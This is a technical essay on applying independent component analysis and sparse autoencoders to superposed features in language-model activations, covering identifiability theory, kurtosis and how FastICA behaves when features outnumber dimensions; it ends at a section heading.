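# Independent component analysis for superposed neural features, and the effect of activation outliers

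## Superposed features and the two methods for finding them

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a statistical method for splitting mixed signals into the separate sources that produced them. Signal processing researchers worked out most of its theory in the 1990s for problems such as separating voices on a recording, and neuroscientists use it on recordings of brain activity. Some researchers who study the insides of neural networks now use ICA to try to separate a language model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, which they suspect are also mixtures. The more common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small neural network trained on the activations of a larger one.

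Researchers turn to these methods because individual neurons are often hard to interpret. A neuron is a single number in one layer of a network. The obvious way to interpret it is to collect the inputs on which it is large and look for what they have in common, but often they have nothing in common. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. In a small language model, they found one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

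The leading explanation is superposition. An activation is the vector of numbers that a network holds at one layer for one token (a word or a piece of a word). Suppose this vector has d dimensions and the network represents each feature, or property of the input, as a direction in that d-dimensional space. At most d directions can all be at right angles to one another. A network in superposition stores m features, where m is greater than d, so some of the directions overlap and there are too few neurons for each feature to have its own.

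As an equation, the hypothesis is

x = As

where x is the activation, a column of d numbers. The vector s has m entries, one for the strength of each feature on this token, and nearly all of them are zero. The matrix A has d rows and m columns, and each column is the direction of one feature. To build x, scale each column by the strength of its feature and add up the results.

Most of the work on language models applies this picture to the residual stream, the running vector that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. In Pythia-70M, a small model that interpretability researchers often use, the residual stream has 512 dimensions. By construction, it is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything the layers so far have added. Writing it as a sum over features, x = As, is a further assumption. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, treat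 this assumption as a useful approximation with known exceptions, since some properties seem to occupy curved surfaces or several interacting subspaces rather than single directions.

### Why the features have to be rare

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out in full the smallest example, which has two features and one dimension. Let s₁ be the feature "the text is in French" and s₂ the feature "the text mentions a dog". Each is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The network stores both in a single number, x = s₁ − s₂. A decoder that reads a positive x as French, a negative x as a dog, and zero as neither is right whenever at most one feature is on. When both are on, they cancel to give x = 0, and the decoder wrongly reports neither.

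At p = 0.01 that failure happens on one token in ten thousand, whereas a network that kept French and dropped the dog would be wrong on one token in a hundred. The expected squared error is 2p² if the features share the dimension and p if one is dropped, so sharing gives the lower error whenever p is below one half. The decoder has to be nonlinear, though. Shi and colleagues show that the best linear readout of x captures exactly half the variance of each feature, no matter how rare the features are.

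The more features there are, the more rarely each one must switch on. Shi and colleagues restate a classical lower bound of m(m − d)/d on the total squared overlap among m unit vectors in d dimensions. For 4,096 features in 512 dimensions, the average is at least 7 per feature. Projecting x onto one feature's direction gives that feature's own value, 0 or 1, plus noise from all the others. If the features switch on independently with probability p and the overlaps are as small as the bound allows, the noise has variance 7p(1 − p). Its standard deviation is about 0.26 when p = 0.01, roughly a quarter of the signal, and about 1.3 when p = 0.5, which is larger than the signal.

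Small trained networks, at least, behave this way. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were nearly always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

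That large language models do the same is still a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress, and polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for it. If two features are at right angles to each other but rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes, both neurons are polysemantic even though the features don't overlap. Bricken and colleagues describe a hypothetical network with one neuron that can only be on or off, and four mutually exclusive, equally common features that each predict a different next token. If the neuron responds to one feature, the average prediction loss is about 0.8. If it responds to two, the loss is about 0.7. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even without superposition. So x = As with m greater than d is a working assumption here, and recovering interpretable directions from activations does not by itself confirm it.

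### Voices in a room, and dictionaries

Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, introduce ICA with two people talking at once in a room that has two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices, with weights that depend on how far away the speakers are:

x₁ = a₁₁s₁ + a₁₂s₂
x₂ = a₂₁s₁ + a₂₂s₂

This example also has the form x = As, where x is the recordings, s is the voices, and the mixing matrix A is the table of weights. Anyone who knew A could invert it to recover the voices. ICA has to estimate both A and s from the recordings alone. It can do this because it assumes that the sources are statistically independent, so the value of one voice at a given instant gives no information about the other. In a language model, the coordinates of the residual stream correspond to the microphones, the tokens to the instants, and the features to the voices.

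The method relies on the central limit theorem, by which sums of independent variables tend towards a Gaussian distribution. A mixture of two voices is therefore usually closer to Gaussian than either voice alone, so the least Gaussian weighted combinations of the two recordings should be the single voices.

FastICA, the standard algorithm, first whitens the data with a linear transformation, after which every direction has unit variance and no two coordinates correlate. Only a rotation then remains unknown, and FastICA searches for the one whose coordinates are least Gaussian. For 512-dimensional activations, whitening roughly halves the number of unknowns, from the 262,144 entries of a general mixing matrix to the 130,816 degrees of freedom of a rotation. Each component that FastICA returns is a direction with a signed score on every token.

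ICA cannot separate Gaussian sources. Two independent Gaussians of equal variance form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation, so the original axes cannot be recovered from the data. *Independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen, 2013) lists three conditions under which ICA recovers the sources up to their order, sign and scale: the sources are independent, they are non-Gaussian, and the mixing matrix is square and invertible. (The next section covers the theorems behind this and how far they apply when the mixing matrix A is not square.) Features in language are surely not strictly independent, since a text in French is more likely than most to mention Paris. But Hyvärinen notes that ICA often estimates the decomposition quite well even when the components are far from independent, so independence may be the least worrying of the three conditions.

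An SAE relies on sparsity instead of independence. It is a network with one hidden layer, trained to reproduce its input. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) uses a version in which an encoder computes a code c = ReLU(Mx + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation as Mᵀc. The rows of M are the dictionary, a list of directions, and the designer chooses how many it contains. The training loss penalises both errors in the rebuilt activation and large codes, so that only a few entries of c are nonzero on any token. If training works well, the dictionary approximates the columns of A and the code approximates s.

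Researchers can choose the length of an SAE's dictionary. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries ranging from 512 entries to 131,072. When the dictionary is longer than the activation, there are fewer equations (d) than unknowns (m) even if A is known perfectly, and only the requirement that s be sparse determines the solution. Finding the sparsest solution exactly is computationally intractable in general. The encoder quickly estimates it with one matrix multiplication and a threshold. Bricken and colleagues saw this simplicity as an advantage, because a stronger algorithm might extract features that the model itself cannot access, whereas the encoder has much the same form as a layer of the model.

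### Sparse means non-Gaussian

ICA makes no mention of sparsity, and yet a rarely active feature is close to an ideal source for it. The link is excess kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For a variable y with mean μ it is

E[(y − μ)⁴] / (E[(y − μ)²])² − 3

and the 3 is there to make the value zero for a Gaussian. Flat distributions have negative excess kurtosis. Positive values belong to variables that stay near their average most of the time and occasionally land far from it.

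A feature that is on with probability p fits that last description when p is small. Its mean is p and its variance is p(1 − p). The fourth power of its distance from the mean averages p(1 − p)⁴ + (1 − p)p⁴, which simplifies to p(1 − p)(1 − 3p(1 − p)). Dividing by the squared variance and subtracting 3 gives

excess kurtosis = (1 − 6p(1 − p)) / (p(1 − p))

The excess kurtosis is about 95 at p = 0.01 and about 995 at p = 0.001, and for small p it is roughly 1/p. Real features presumably vary in strength when they are on, which makes the tails of rare features even heavier. For common features, excess kurtosis can fail to detect non-Gaussianity. It falls to about 5 at p = 0.1 and passes through zero near p = 0.21, even though a variable that takes only two values is far from Gaussian. Its minimum is −2, for a feature that is on half the time.

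Excess kurtosis falls quickly when independent sources are mixed. Suppose the sources are independent, each with unit variance and the same excess kurtosis, and y is a weighted sum of them whose squared weights add up to 1. Then the excess kurtosis of y is the common value times the sum of the fourth powers of the weights. An equal mixture of two features with p = 0.01 has an excess kurtosis of about 47.5, half that of either feature alone. For an equal mixture of a hundred such features it is 0.95, and the distribution is hard to tell from a bell curve by eye. A search for the highest kurtosis therefore favors single features over mixtures.

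There is some sign of this in real models. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, took a million activations per layer from each of three language models (GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base), scaled each activation to unit length, and measured excess kurtosis along different sets of directions. Activations were close to Gaussian along random directions. Excess kurtosis was clearly higher along the directions in published SAE dictionaries, and highest along ICA components. ICA looks for non-Gaussian directions, so its result mostly confirms that the optimiser worked. The SAE result is more informative because those dictionaries weren't trained to have high kurtosis, although a penalty on large codes probably raises it too.

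So ICA looks well suited to the task, and it needs no large dictionary. But activations differ from the standard ICA setting in two ways.

One is the shape of A. Standard ICA assumes as many sources as dimensions, so it returns at most 512 components from 512-dimensional activations, even if the model stores 4,096 features. No direction can isolate a feature when the others overlap with it. In the crowded example above, with p = 0.01 and the overlaps spread evenly, the excess kurtosis along a feature's own direction is about 1.5, whereas the formula for a lone feature gives 95. A random direction in the same space has about 0.07, so the true directions still stand out, but much less than they would without overlap. It is not obvious what an algorithm built for square mixtures will return when there are more features than dimensions.

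The other problem is outliers. Kurtosis depends on fourth powers, and Hyvärinen and Oja warn that a few observations in the tails can determine its value. Replacing one of a million Gaussian draws with a value 100 standard deviations from the mean raises the sample's excess kurtosis from about 0 to about 98, which is higher than that of a genuine feature that is on for one token in a hundred. FastICA usually relies on a measure less sensitive to outliers than kurtosis, but the residual stream contains values hundreds or thousands of times larger than typical, at a few fixed coordinates and on a few tokens. Liu and Han list tokens with very large activations among the reasons off-the-shelf ICA is unreliable on language models. A search for the least Gaussian direction could end at one of these values instead of a feature.

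## When the mixing directions can be identified at all

If two different mixing matrices could both have produced the distribution of the activations x, no algorithm, including FastICA, could tell which one was real, even with unlimited data. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, call a model identifiable when different parameter settings always give different distributions. They stress that identifiability is a property of the model and does not depend on the estimation method.

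In ICA, "A is identifiable" has the slightly looser meaning that A can be determined up to the order and scale of its columns. This is because x stays the same if we double a column of A and halve its source, or if we reorder the columns and sources together. This matters little for interpretability, since a feature's direction doesn't depend on the length of its column. Each column's sign is also undetermined, but if a feature is never negative, its skewed distribution shows which way it points.

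### Why Gaussian sources fail

Take d independent Gaussian sources with zero mean and unit variance. Their joint density is

p(s) = (2π)^(−d/2) exp(−‖s‖²/2)

which depends only on the distance of s from the origin. Now let x = Us, where U is any rotation. A rotation changes no distances, so x has exactly the same density as s, and U appears nowhere in it. Whitened Gaussian data therefore hold no trace of the rotation that FastICA looks for.

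Counting equations and unknowns gives the same answer. A zero-mean Gaussian distribution is fully determined by its covariance matrix. In 512 dimensions that matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, about half as many as A, and the shortfall equals the number of degrees of freedom in the undetermined rotation. Statisticians knew of this problem long before ICA because it also occurs in factor analysis, an older method that assumes Gaussian factors. Non-Gaussian sources avoid the problem because their higher moments supply more equations.

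### As many sources as dimensions

Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, presented ICA as an extension of principal component analysis, which can make components uncorrelated but not independent. He proved that if A is square and invertible and the sources are independent and not constant, then A is identifiable if and only if at most one source is Gaussian. A single Gaussian source is allowed because whitening makes the columns of A orthogonal, so the other d − 1 columns determine the direction of the last. With two Gaussian sources, any pair of perpendicular axes in the plane spanned by their whitened columns fits equally well.

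The theorem rests on a result that Darmois and Skitovich published separately in 1953. If two weighted sums of independent variables s₁, …, sₙ are independent of each other, then every variable with a nonzero weight in both sums must be Gaussian (or constant).

The sum and difference of the French and dog features from the previous section are uncorrelated, because the two features have equal variance. But they are dependent, because the difference is 0 when the sum is 0 or 2, and either 1 or −1 when the sum is 1. A method that requires independence will therefore reject them as candidates for the sources.

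Pavan and Miranda (2018), in *On the Darmois-Skitovich Theorem and Spatial Independence in Blind Source Separation*, go through the proof in steps. It uses the characteristic function, which is the Fourier transform of a distribution. When independent variables add, the logarithms of their characteristic functions add too. Write ψᵢ for the logarithm belonging to sᵢ, and let aᵢ and bᵢ be its weights in the two sums. The log characteristic function of the pair of sums, evaluated at (t, u), is then

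ψ₁(a₁t + b₁u) + … + ψₙ(aₙt + bₙu)

If the two sums are independent, this must also equal some function of t alone plus some function of u alone, so everything that mixes t with u has to cancel. Squares can manage this, since (t + u)² + (t − u)² = 2t² + 2u². Some higher polynomials can too, given enough terms, but a lemma shows that nothing other than polynomials can. Each ψᵢ is therefore a polynomial. By a theorem of Marcinkiewicz, the only variables with a polynomial log characteristic function are constants and Gaussians. (Sources that enter both sums in the same proportion need a separate argument, which uses a theorem of Cramér.)

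Comon's theorem follows from Darmois–Skitovich. Suppose a method finds a matrix W that makes the outputs y = Wx independent, and let M = WA, so that y = Ms. If M only reorders and rescales the sources, the method has succeeded. Otherwise, at least two columns of M have two or more nonzero entries, because M is a rotation apart from scaling. At least two sources then each contribute to more than one output. By Darmois–Skitovich, both are Gaussian, which contradicts the assumption that at most one source is Gaussian. The argument compares only two outputs at a time, so pairwise independence is enough.

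None of this requires the sources to have a smooth density, which matters because a neural feature that is exactly zero on most tokens doesn't have one.

### More sources than dimensions

When m is greater than d, no W can undo A, and the argument about M fails, but the argument about characteristic functions still holds. *Contributions to Theory and Algorithms of Independent Component Analysis and Signal Separation* (Eriksson, 2004) presents the result, which Eriksson proved with Visa Koivunen. If no source is Gaussian, A is identifiable if and only if no two of its columns are collinear, meaning that none is a multiple of another. This is true for any number of sources in two or more dimensions, which Eriksson found "rather striking".

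The log characteristic function of x at a vector u is the sum of the terms ψⱼ(u·aⱼ), where aⱼ is the j-th column of A. As a function of u, each term varies only along aⱼ. Suppose a second matrix B, with its own independent sources, gives the same distribution. The sums for A and B must then be equal. If A has a column whose direction is missing from B, the term for that column has to cancel against terms that vary along other directions, and again only polynomials can do that. The source for that column would then have to be Gaussian. If no sources are Gaussian, every column of A has a parallel column in B, and vice versa.

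If two columns of the mixing matrix are collinear, the distribution depends only on their combined source. The pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found in their toy network avoids this problem, since no two of its five directions lie on one line. Their arrangement of two pairs of opposite features does not, because opposite directions are collinear. The next section covers such pairs.

Identifying the mixing directions this way does not depend on sparsity. Podosinnikova, Perry and colleagues (2019) state in *Overcomplete Independent Component Analysis via SDP* that uniqueness in their approach comes from the independence of the sources. In principle, a feature that is active on half of all tokens is as identifiable as a rare one.

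A distribution in 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2 Small's residual stream, can determine far more than 768 mixing directions. The fourth-order cumulant, a many-variable relative of excess kurtosis, helps show why. For x = As, this cumulant is a sum with one term per source, and each term depends only on that source's column of A and fourth cumulant. In 768 dimensions the cumulant has about 14.6 billion distinct entries. A decomposition theorem that Wang and Seigal (2026) use in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* implies that, for typical columns and sources with nonzero fourth cumulants, these entries alone determine A for any number of sources up to about 19 million.

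### One Gaussian source among many

Wang and Seigal show that in the overcomplete case, whether the mixing matrix A can be identified when one source is Gaussian depends on A, and they give the exact condition. Assuming no two columns of A are collinear, A is identifiable for every choice of sources with at most one Gaussian if and only if no weighted sum of the matrices aaᵀ, one for each column a, equals bbᵀ for some direction b that isn't collinear with any column. Eriksson had concluded that A can never be identified in the overcomplete case if even one source is Gaussian. His counterexample is correct, but it doesn't extend to every A.

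The condition involves only products of two entries because a Gaussian's cumulants above the second are zero. The Gaussian source's column therefore does not affect the fourth-order cumulant and has to be recovered from the covariance matrix, which is a weighted sum of the matrices aaᵀ, where each a is a column of the mixing matrix. If some bbᵀ can also be written as a weighted sum of these matrices, b can replace the Gaussian source's true column if the variances of the other sources change to compensate.

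Wang and Seigal's smallest failing example has two dimensions and three sources, with columns a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (0, 1) and a₃ = (1, 1). The new direction is b = (1, 2), because

bbᵀ = −a₁a₁ᵀ + 2a₂a₂ᵀ + 2a₃a₃ᵀ

To turn this into an actual ambiguity, let e₁ and e₂ be independent exponential variables and g₁ and g₂ independent standard Gaussians. Give the columns a₁, a₂ and a₃ the sources

e₁,  e₂ − g₁ + g₂,  g₁ + g₂

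These are independent, since g₁ + g₂ and g₂ − g₁ are independent Gaussians. Adding up the columns gives x₁ = e₁ + g₁ + g₂ and x₂ = e₂ + 2g₂. Now keep a₁ and a₂, replace a₃ with b, and use the sources

e₁ + g₁,  e₂,  g₂

These are also independent and give the same x₁ and x₂. No amount of data could show whether the Gaussian source lies along (1, 1) or (1, 2). The other two directions are the same in both versions.

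Many more sources can be identified in higher dimensions. A symmetric d-by-d matrix has d(d + 1)/2 free entries, and the matrices of the form bbᵀ make up only a d-dimensional surface. The weighted sums of m of these matrices generally miss the rest of the surface as long as m is at most d(d + 1)/2 − d, which equals d(d − 1)/2. Wang and Seigal prove that a generic A, such as one with columns drawn at random from a continuous distribution, is identifiable up to this number of sources. For d = 768 the bound is 294,528, and A is not identifiable with one more source. For some other values of d, A may or may not be identifiable with one source over the bound. For d = 512 the bound is 130,816, which is 256 less than the size of the largest dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained on their layer of 512 neurons.

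These numbers limit only whether the data determine the column of the Gaussian source. The columns of the non-Gaussian sources are unique on either side of the bound, so the numbers don't limit how many features ICA could find.

Sparse features probably avoid even this ambiguity. In the example, the second source contains a Gaussian part, −g₁ + g₂, which the second version moves elsewhere. A feature that is exactly zero on most tokens cannot contain an independent Gaussian part, because adding one would spread out the spike at zero. The only other option is to move variance from the Gaussian source to the others, which is impossible because a₃a₃ᵀ is not a sum of positive multiples of the corresponding matrices for other directions.

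### Recovering the sources

The discussion so far concerns whether the data determine A. Knowing A is enough to recover s in the square case, but not when there are more sources than dimensions (m > d), because no linear map can turn d numbers into m independent ones.

With the three columns above, the activation (1, 1) could mean that the third source is on with strength 1, or that the first two are both on with strength 1, and knowing A doesn't settle which. If each source is on with probability 0.01, the single source is 99 times as likely as the pair, so it is the better guess, but only because the sources are sparse.

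If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variances, the best linear estimate of s from x captures, on average, d/m of a feature's variance, however the columns are arranged. This fraction is one half for two features in one dimension, as Shi and colleagues found, and one eighth for 4,096 features in 512 dimensions.

Eriksson calls a model unique if the data determine both A and the distribution of every source. One of his sufficient conditions allows up to 220 sources in ten dimensions, provided the sources are non-Gaussian with finite variance and their characteristic functions are never zero. The characteristic function of a feature that is zero on more than half of all tokens is never zero. In 768 dimensions the same formula allows about 75.8 million sources, unless the columns of A are specially arranged. So the activations could in principle determine how often each feature is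 on and how strong it tends to be, without determining whether it is on for a given token.

For interpretability, the directions alone are useful because a researcher can add a feature's direction to the residual stream, or remove it, and observe how the model's behavior changes. But researchers usually work out what a direction means by reading the tokens where the feature is strong, which requires at least an estimate of s.

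### How well the assumptions fit activations

All these theorems assume that x = As holds exactly, with independent sources and a known distribution. Activations violate these assumptions in several ways.

Linearity is the most important assumption. Hyvärinen and colleagues review a construction by Darmois from the 1950s which shows that independence cannot identify the components if the mixing can be any smooth invertible function. For any two variables x₁ and x₂, the conditional distribution function of x₂ given x₁ yields a new variable that is independent of x₁. The same construction works after any initial transformation, so there are infinitely many sets of "independent components" and no basis for choosing among them. The residual stream is a sum by construction, which gives some reason to hope that features add. The theorems would not cover curved or interacting features, and they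 do not cover some routine preprocessing. For example, Liu and Han scaled each activation to unit length, which multiplies all the feature strengths on a token by a common factor. Strengths that were independent before this step are generally dependent after it.

Features are certainly dependent to some degree. Suppose a model has a direction a for "animal" and a direction b for "dog", and the dog feature is on only when the animal feature is. The activations then contain a for other animals and a + b for dogs. The same activations can be described with a feature "dog" along a + b and a feature "animal other than a dog" along a. Both descriptions reproduce every activation exactly, and neither has independent sources, so the theorems give no reason to prefer either. Experiments with FastICA are better evidence than these proofs of how much dependence matters in practice.

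Davies (2004), in *Identifiability issues in noisy ICA*, showed that the mixing is still identifiable under Gaussian noise, although the noise covariance is only partly identifiable. Comon's theorem allows only one Gaussian source, and Gaussian noise in every dimension amounts to d extra ones, but these make only their own directions ambiguous. Noise does prevent exact recovery of s, even in the square case. In activations, much of the "noise" is probably the sum of many weak features, which is close to Gaussian. The directions of these features are identifiable in principle but may be impossible to find in practice.

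The remaining assumption is that the full distribution is known. A researcher has only a finite sample, and a feature that is on for one token in a million has about a 37% chance of never appearing in a million tokens. If it appears once, it looks like any other outlier. Adding features also brings the mixture closer to Gaussian, by the central limit theorem, and Eriksson suggested that the practical limit depends on how fast this happens. Wang and Seigal tested their own method on simulated mixtures in six dimensions and found that its error fell as the sample grew, but they leave open how much data the overcomplete case requires.

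They also ran it on real data, cutting photographs into 800,000 patches of 49 pixels, splitting the patches into two halves, and fitting 114 sources to each half. The directions found for the Gaussian source in the two fits had a cosine similarity of 0.99, and the other 113 columns matched by eye. That is encouraging for a problem with more than twice as many sources as dimensions, though fits to two halves of one dataset can match and still be wrong if the model doesn't suit the data. The problem is also much smaller than one with thousands of features in 768 dimensions.

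Of these difficulties, only the shortage of data gets worse as features are added, and it is a practical limit, so superposition alone does not stop the activations from determining the feature directions. It does undermine FastICA's shortcut of searching only among sets of perpendicular directions. As Podosinnikova and colleagues point out, one can still whiten the data when sources outnumber dimensions, but the whitened mixing matrix has more columns than rows, so its columns cannot all be perpendicular.

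## What FastICA returns when features outnumber dimensions

FastICA assumes that a mixture has no more sources than dimensions. It does not check this, so it returns a full set of components even when superposed features outnumber the dimensions. Whether those components match any features depends mainly on how the features are arranged, how strong they are and how often they occur together.

### The algorithm

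*A Family of Fixed-Point Algorithms for Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen) introduced the general form of FastICA. The algorithm runs as follows on a sample of activations.

1. Centre the data by subtracting the average activation from every activation.
2. Whiten the data. Compute the covariance matrix C and multiply each centred activation by C^(−1/2). Call the result z.
3. Start from a random unit vector w. Its score on a token is y = w·z. Replace w with E[z g(y)] − E[g′(y)] w, where E is an average over tokens and g is the derivative of the contrast function, then rescale w to unit length.
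4. Make w perpendicular to the other components.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until w stops changing, ignoring its sign.

*fICA* (Miettinen, Nordhausen and Taskinen, 2018) compares two common ways to do step 4. Deflation finds one component at a time and subtracts from each new w its projections onto the earlier ones, so errors in early components carry over to later ones. The symmetric version updates all the components together, as rows of a matrix W, and replaces W with (WWᵀ)^(−1/2)W, which spreads the errors evenly. Researchers usually prefer the symmetric version, although deflation can do better when some components are much easier to find than others. Liu and Han used the symmetric version on language models.

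The contrast function G measures how far a score is from Gaussian. FastICA looks for directions where the absolute value of E[G(y)] is large. Miettinen and colleagues list the three usual choices:

| Contrast | G(y) | g(y) |
|---|---|---|
| Kurtosis | (y⁴ − 3)/4 | y³ |
| Log-cosh | log cosh y − 0.375 | tanh y |
| Gaussian | −exp(−y²/2) + 0.707 | y exp(−y²/2) |

The constants make E[G(y)] zero for a Gaussian score with unit variance. The kurtosis contrast is a quarter of the excess kurtosis. The other two functions grow more slowly, so outliers affect them less. In a square mixture, only the kurtosis contrast is guaranteed to converge to the right directions as the sample grows. However, Miettinen and colleagues describe the known counterexamples for the other two as quite artificial.

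The kurtosis contrast also makes it easy to see why the update works. Scale every source to unit variance. Let bⱼ be the whitened version of the j-th column of A, that is, C^(−1/2)aⱼ, and let qⱼ = w·bⱼ, which is the weight of source j in the score. If the sources are independent and have excess kurtoses κ₁, …, κₘ, then step 3 amounts to

w ← κ₁q₁³b₁ + … + κₘqₘ³bₘ

followed by the rescaling. When there are as many sources as dimensions, the vectors bⱼ are perpendicular and have unit length, so the update just cubes each weight and multiplies it by that source's kurtosis. Suppose two equally sparse features start with weights 0.8 and 0.6. One update changes these to 0.92 and 0.39, a second to 0.997 and 0.075, and after a third the smaller weight is about 0.0004. This is why FastICA is fast, and Hyvärinen reports that it usually needs fewer than ten iterations.

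The formula still holds when there are more sources than dimensions. But the vectors bⱼ can't all be orthogonal then, so the cubed weight of one feature also adds to the weights of others.

FastICA converges less reliably on real activations than one would expect from these numbers. The standard rule accepts a fit only when the slowest component has settled. In Liu and Han's fits to the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, 8 layers met this rule, and 10 did when only 95% of the components had to settle. Miettinen and colleagues note that a run that has not converged after 2,000 iterations is often cycling through the same values, so more iterations don't help.

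### At most d components, all perpendicular after whitening

FastICA can return at most d components because they must be perpendicular, though only after whitening. Two features at 60 degrees in a plane cause no difficulty, because whitening stretches the plane until their directions are perpendicular. The same is true of any d features with linearly independent directions, so overlap between features is harmless to ICA until there are more features than dimensions.

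Beyond that point, whitening cannot make all the columns perpendicular or give them all unit length. The squared lengths of the vectors bⱼ add up to d, so they average d/m. The squared length of bⱼ is the largest share of a score's variance that feature j can contribute in any direction. With 4,096 features in 512 dimensions, the average feature can contribute at most one eighth of the variance of any score, and the other features contribute the rest.

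The last components found in a deflation run match features worst. Miettinen and colleagues point out that the other components already determine the final one. In 100 dimensions, if 300 features remain unmatched at that stage and point in random directions, the closest of them will have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the last component.

SAEs have no such constraint, and their directions don't seem to become perpendicular unless training penalizes overlap. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, fine-tuned a 65,536-entry SAE on Gemma 2 2B with penalties of different sizes on the overlap between dictionary directions. Overlap was highest with no penalty and fell steadily as the penalty grew.

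### The pentagon

In a toy network from Elhage and colleagues, five features stored in two dimensions formed a pentagon, with neighbouring directions 72 degrees apart. If the features are independent and equally sparse, the pentagon's symmetry gives the activations the same variance in every direction, so whitening only rescales them. FastICA then returns two perpendicular components, but no two of the five feature directions are perpendicular, so it can match at most one feature exactly.

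The kurtosis contrast doesn't favour even one. Project the activations onto a direction at angle θ. The weight of each feature is the cosine of the angle between its direction and θ. The squares of the five cosines add up to 5/2 and their fourth powers to 15/8, whatever θ is. The excess kurtosis of the projection is therefore

(15/8) / (5/2)² = 0.3

times that of a single feature. For features that are on with probability 0.01, this is about 28.5 in every direction. All the projections are strongly non-Gaussian, but none stands out.

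In the pentagon, the sum of the terms qⱼ³bⱼ in the update formula is a multiple of w, so the update leaves w unchanged. FastICA passes its convergence test immediately and returns the direction it started from, so a second run from another random start gives a different answer. The theorem in the previous section shows that all five directions are identifiable, but the information is in higher moments, which the kurtosis contrast doesn't use. The fifth-order moments, for example, vary with direction.

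Log-cosh does a little better. With deflation, it recovers one of the five feature directions, but only as the second component. At p = 0.01, the absolute value of E[G(y)] is about 0.206 along a feature and 0.210 perpendicular to one, so the first component is weakly drawn to a direction that removes one feature and mixes the other four. The second component must be perpendicular to the first, so it falls on the removed feature. The starting point determines which feature this is. In the symmetric version, rotating the pair of components changes their total contrast by less than 0.1%, so a modest amount of sampling noise could hide the preference for these directions.

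Excess kurtosis can be the same in every direction only if at least d(d + 1)/2 features have nonzero kurtosis, where d is the number of dimensions. That is 3 features in two dimensions and 131,328 in 512, so equal kurtosis is easier to produce in low dimensions. With fewer features, some directions have higher kurtosis than others, but they are not necessarily feature directions.

### Opposite pairs and tetrahedra

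Elhage and colleagues' network also stored features in opposite pairs, which suits ICA well. If one feature points along a and another along −a, they contribute (s₁ − s₂)a to the activation, and ICA treats s₁ − s₂ as one source. If 2d features form d such pairs along perpendicular lines, there are only d combined sources, all independent, and FastICA can find every line.

Each component then merges two features, with positive scores when the first is on and negative scores when the second is on, as with the French and dog features that shared one dimension. A researcher can still identify both features by looking at the strongly positive and strongly negative tokens separately. Liu and Han allow for this by labelling the two sides of a component separately. In their random sample of 150 components, however, they labelled only the side with the strongest score, so that sample would show only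 one feature of each such pair.

ICA does not distinguish between a component whose two sides are separate features and one whose sides are opposite ends of a single property, such as positive and negative sentiment. An SAE with a non-negative code needs two dictionary entries in either case.

Four features in three dimensions fall between these extremes. In small networks they sometimes form the corners of a tetrahedron, with about 109.5 degrees between any two. Here the kurtosis contrast favours the features. The excess kurtosis along a feature's direction is 0.58 of a lone feature's, compared with 0.25 along a direction midway between two features. But the components have to be perpendicular, so they can't all align with features. The best compromise is three directions, each about 16 degrees from a different feature. The fourth feature has no component of its own and appears with equal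 weight in all three. FastICA would therefore return close approximations of three features, with no sign that a fourth exists.

### Random directions

In high dimensions, random directions are a more natural guess than polygons. Take 400 features in 100 dimensions, each on with probability 0.01. Project the activations onto the direction of one feature. That feature has a squared weight of 1, and each of the other 399 has one of about 1/100, so the squared weights sum to 4.99. The fourth powers sum to about 1.12. The excess kurtosis is therefore

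95 × 1.12 / 4.99² ≈ 4.3

whereas the feature alone would have 95. Along a random direction it is about 0.7.

Whitening improves this somewhat because it shrinks the directions where the other features are crowded. Projecting the whitened data onto bⱼ raises the feature's share of the variance from 20% to 25% and the excess kurtosis to about 6.3, which is nine times the excess kurtosis along random directions.

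FastICA still returns only 100 components. For a random 100 of the 400 features, the whitened directions have an average cosine similarity of about 0.87 with their counterparts in the closest perpendicular set. With enough data, FastICA should therefore find approximate versions of up to 100 features and miss the other 300.

Which features FastICA finds depends on their strength. If one feature is three times as strong as the others, it accounts for three quarters of the variance along its whitened direction, where the excess kurtosis is about 53. FastICA should recover such a feature easily.

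A rare feature is an ideal source for ICA only if it is also strong. A feature of ordinary strength that is on for one token in a thousand has an excess kurtosis of 995 by itself, ten times that of its neighbours. But it contributes so little variance that the mixture along its whitened direction has an excess kurtosis of only about 1.7. At a given strength, a feature is easiest to detect when it is just common enough to supply half the variance along its whitened direction.

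Grosse-Wentrup and Buss (2007), in *Overcomplete Independent Component Analysis via Linearly Constrained Minimum Variance Spatial Filtering*, studied an extreme version of this situation, in which there are more sources than sensors, but fewer non-Gaussian sources than sensors, and the rest are Gaussian. They proved that ICA algorithms based on mutual information, a measure of dependence, still recover the mixing columns of the non-Gaussian sources. However, the Gaussian sources still contaminate the scores. To reduce this contamination, they used the recovered columns to build a filter that passes the wanted source and minimises the variance of everything else. On magnetic recordings of brain activity, the filter removed noise better than ordinary ICA.

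By the same reasoning, FastICA should do well on a model with a few hundred strong features and many weak ones whose sum is nearly Gaussian. It would recover the strong features only approximately, because their whitened columns are generally not quite perpendicular, though in hundreds of dimensions they would often be close to perpendicular.

### The 1/R law and the amount of data

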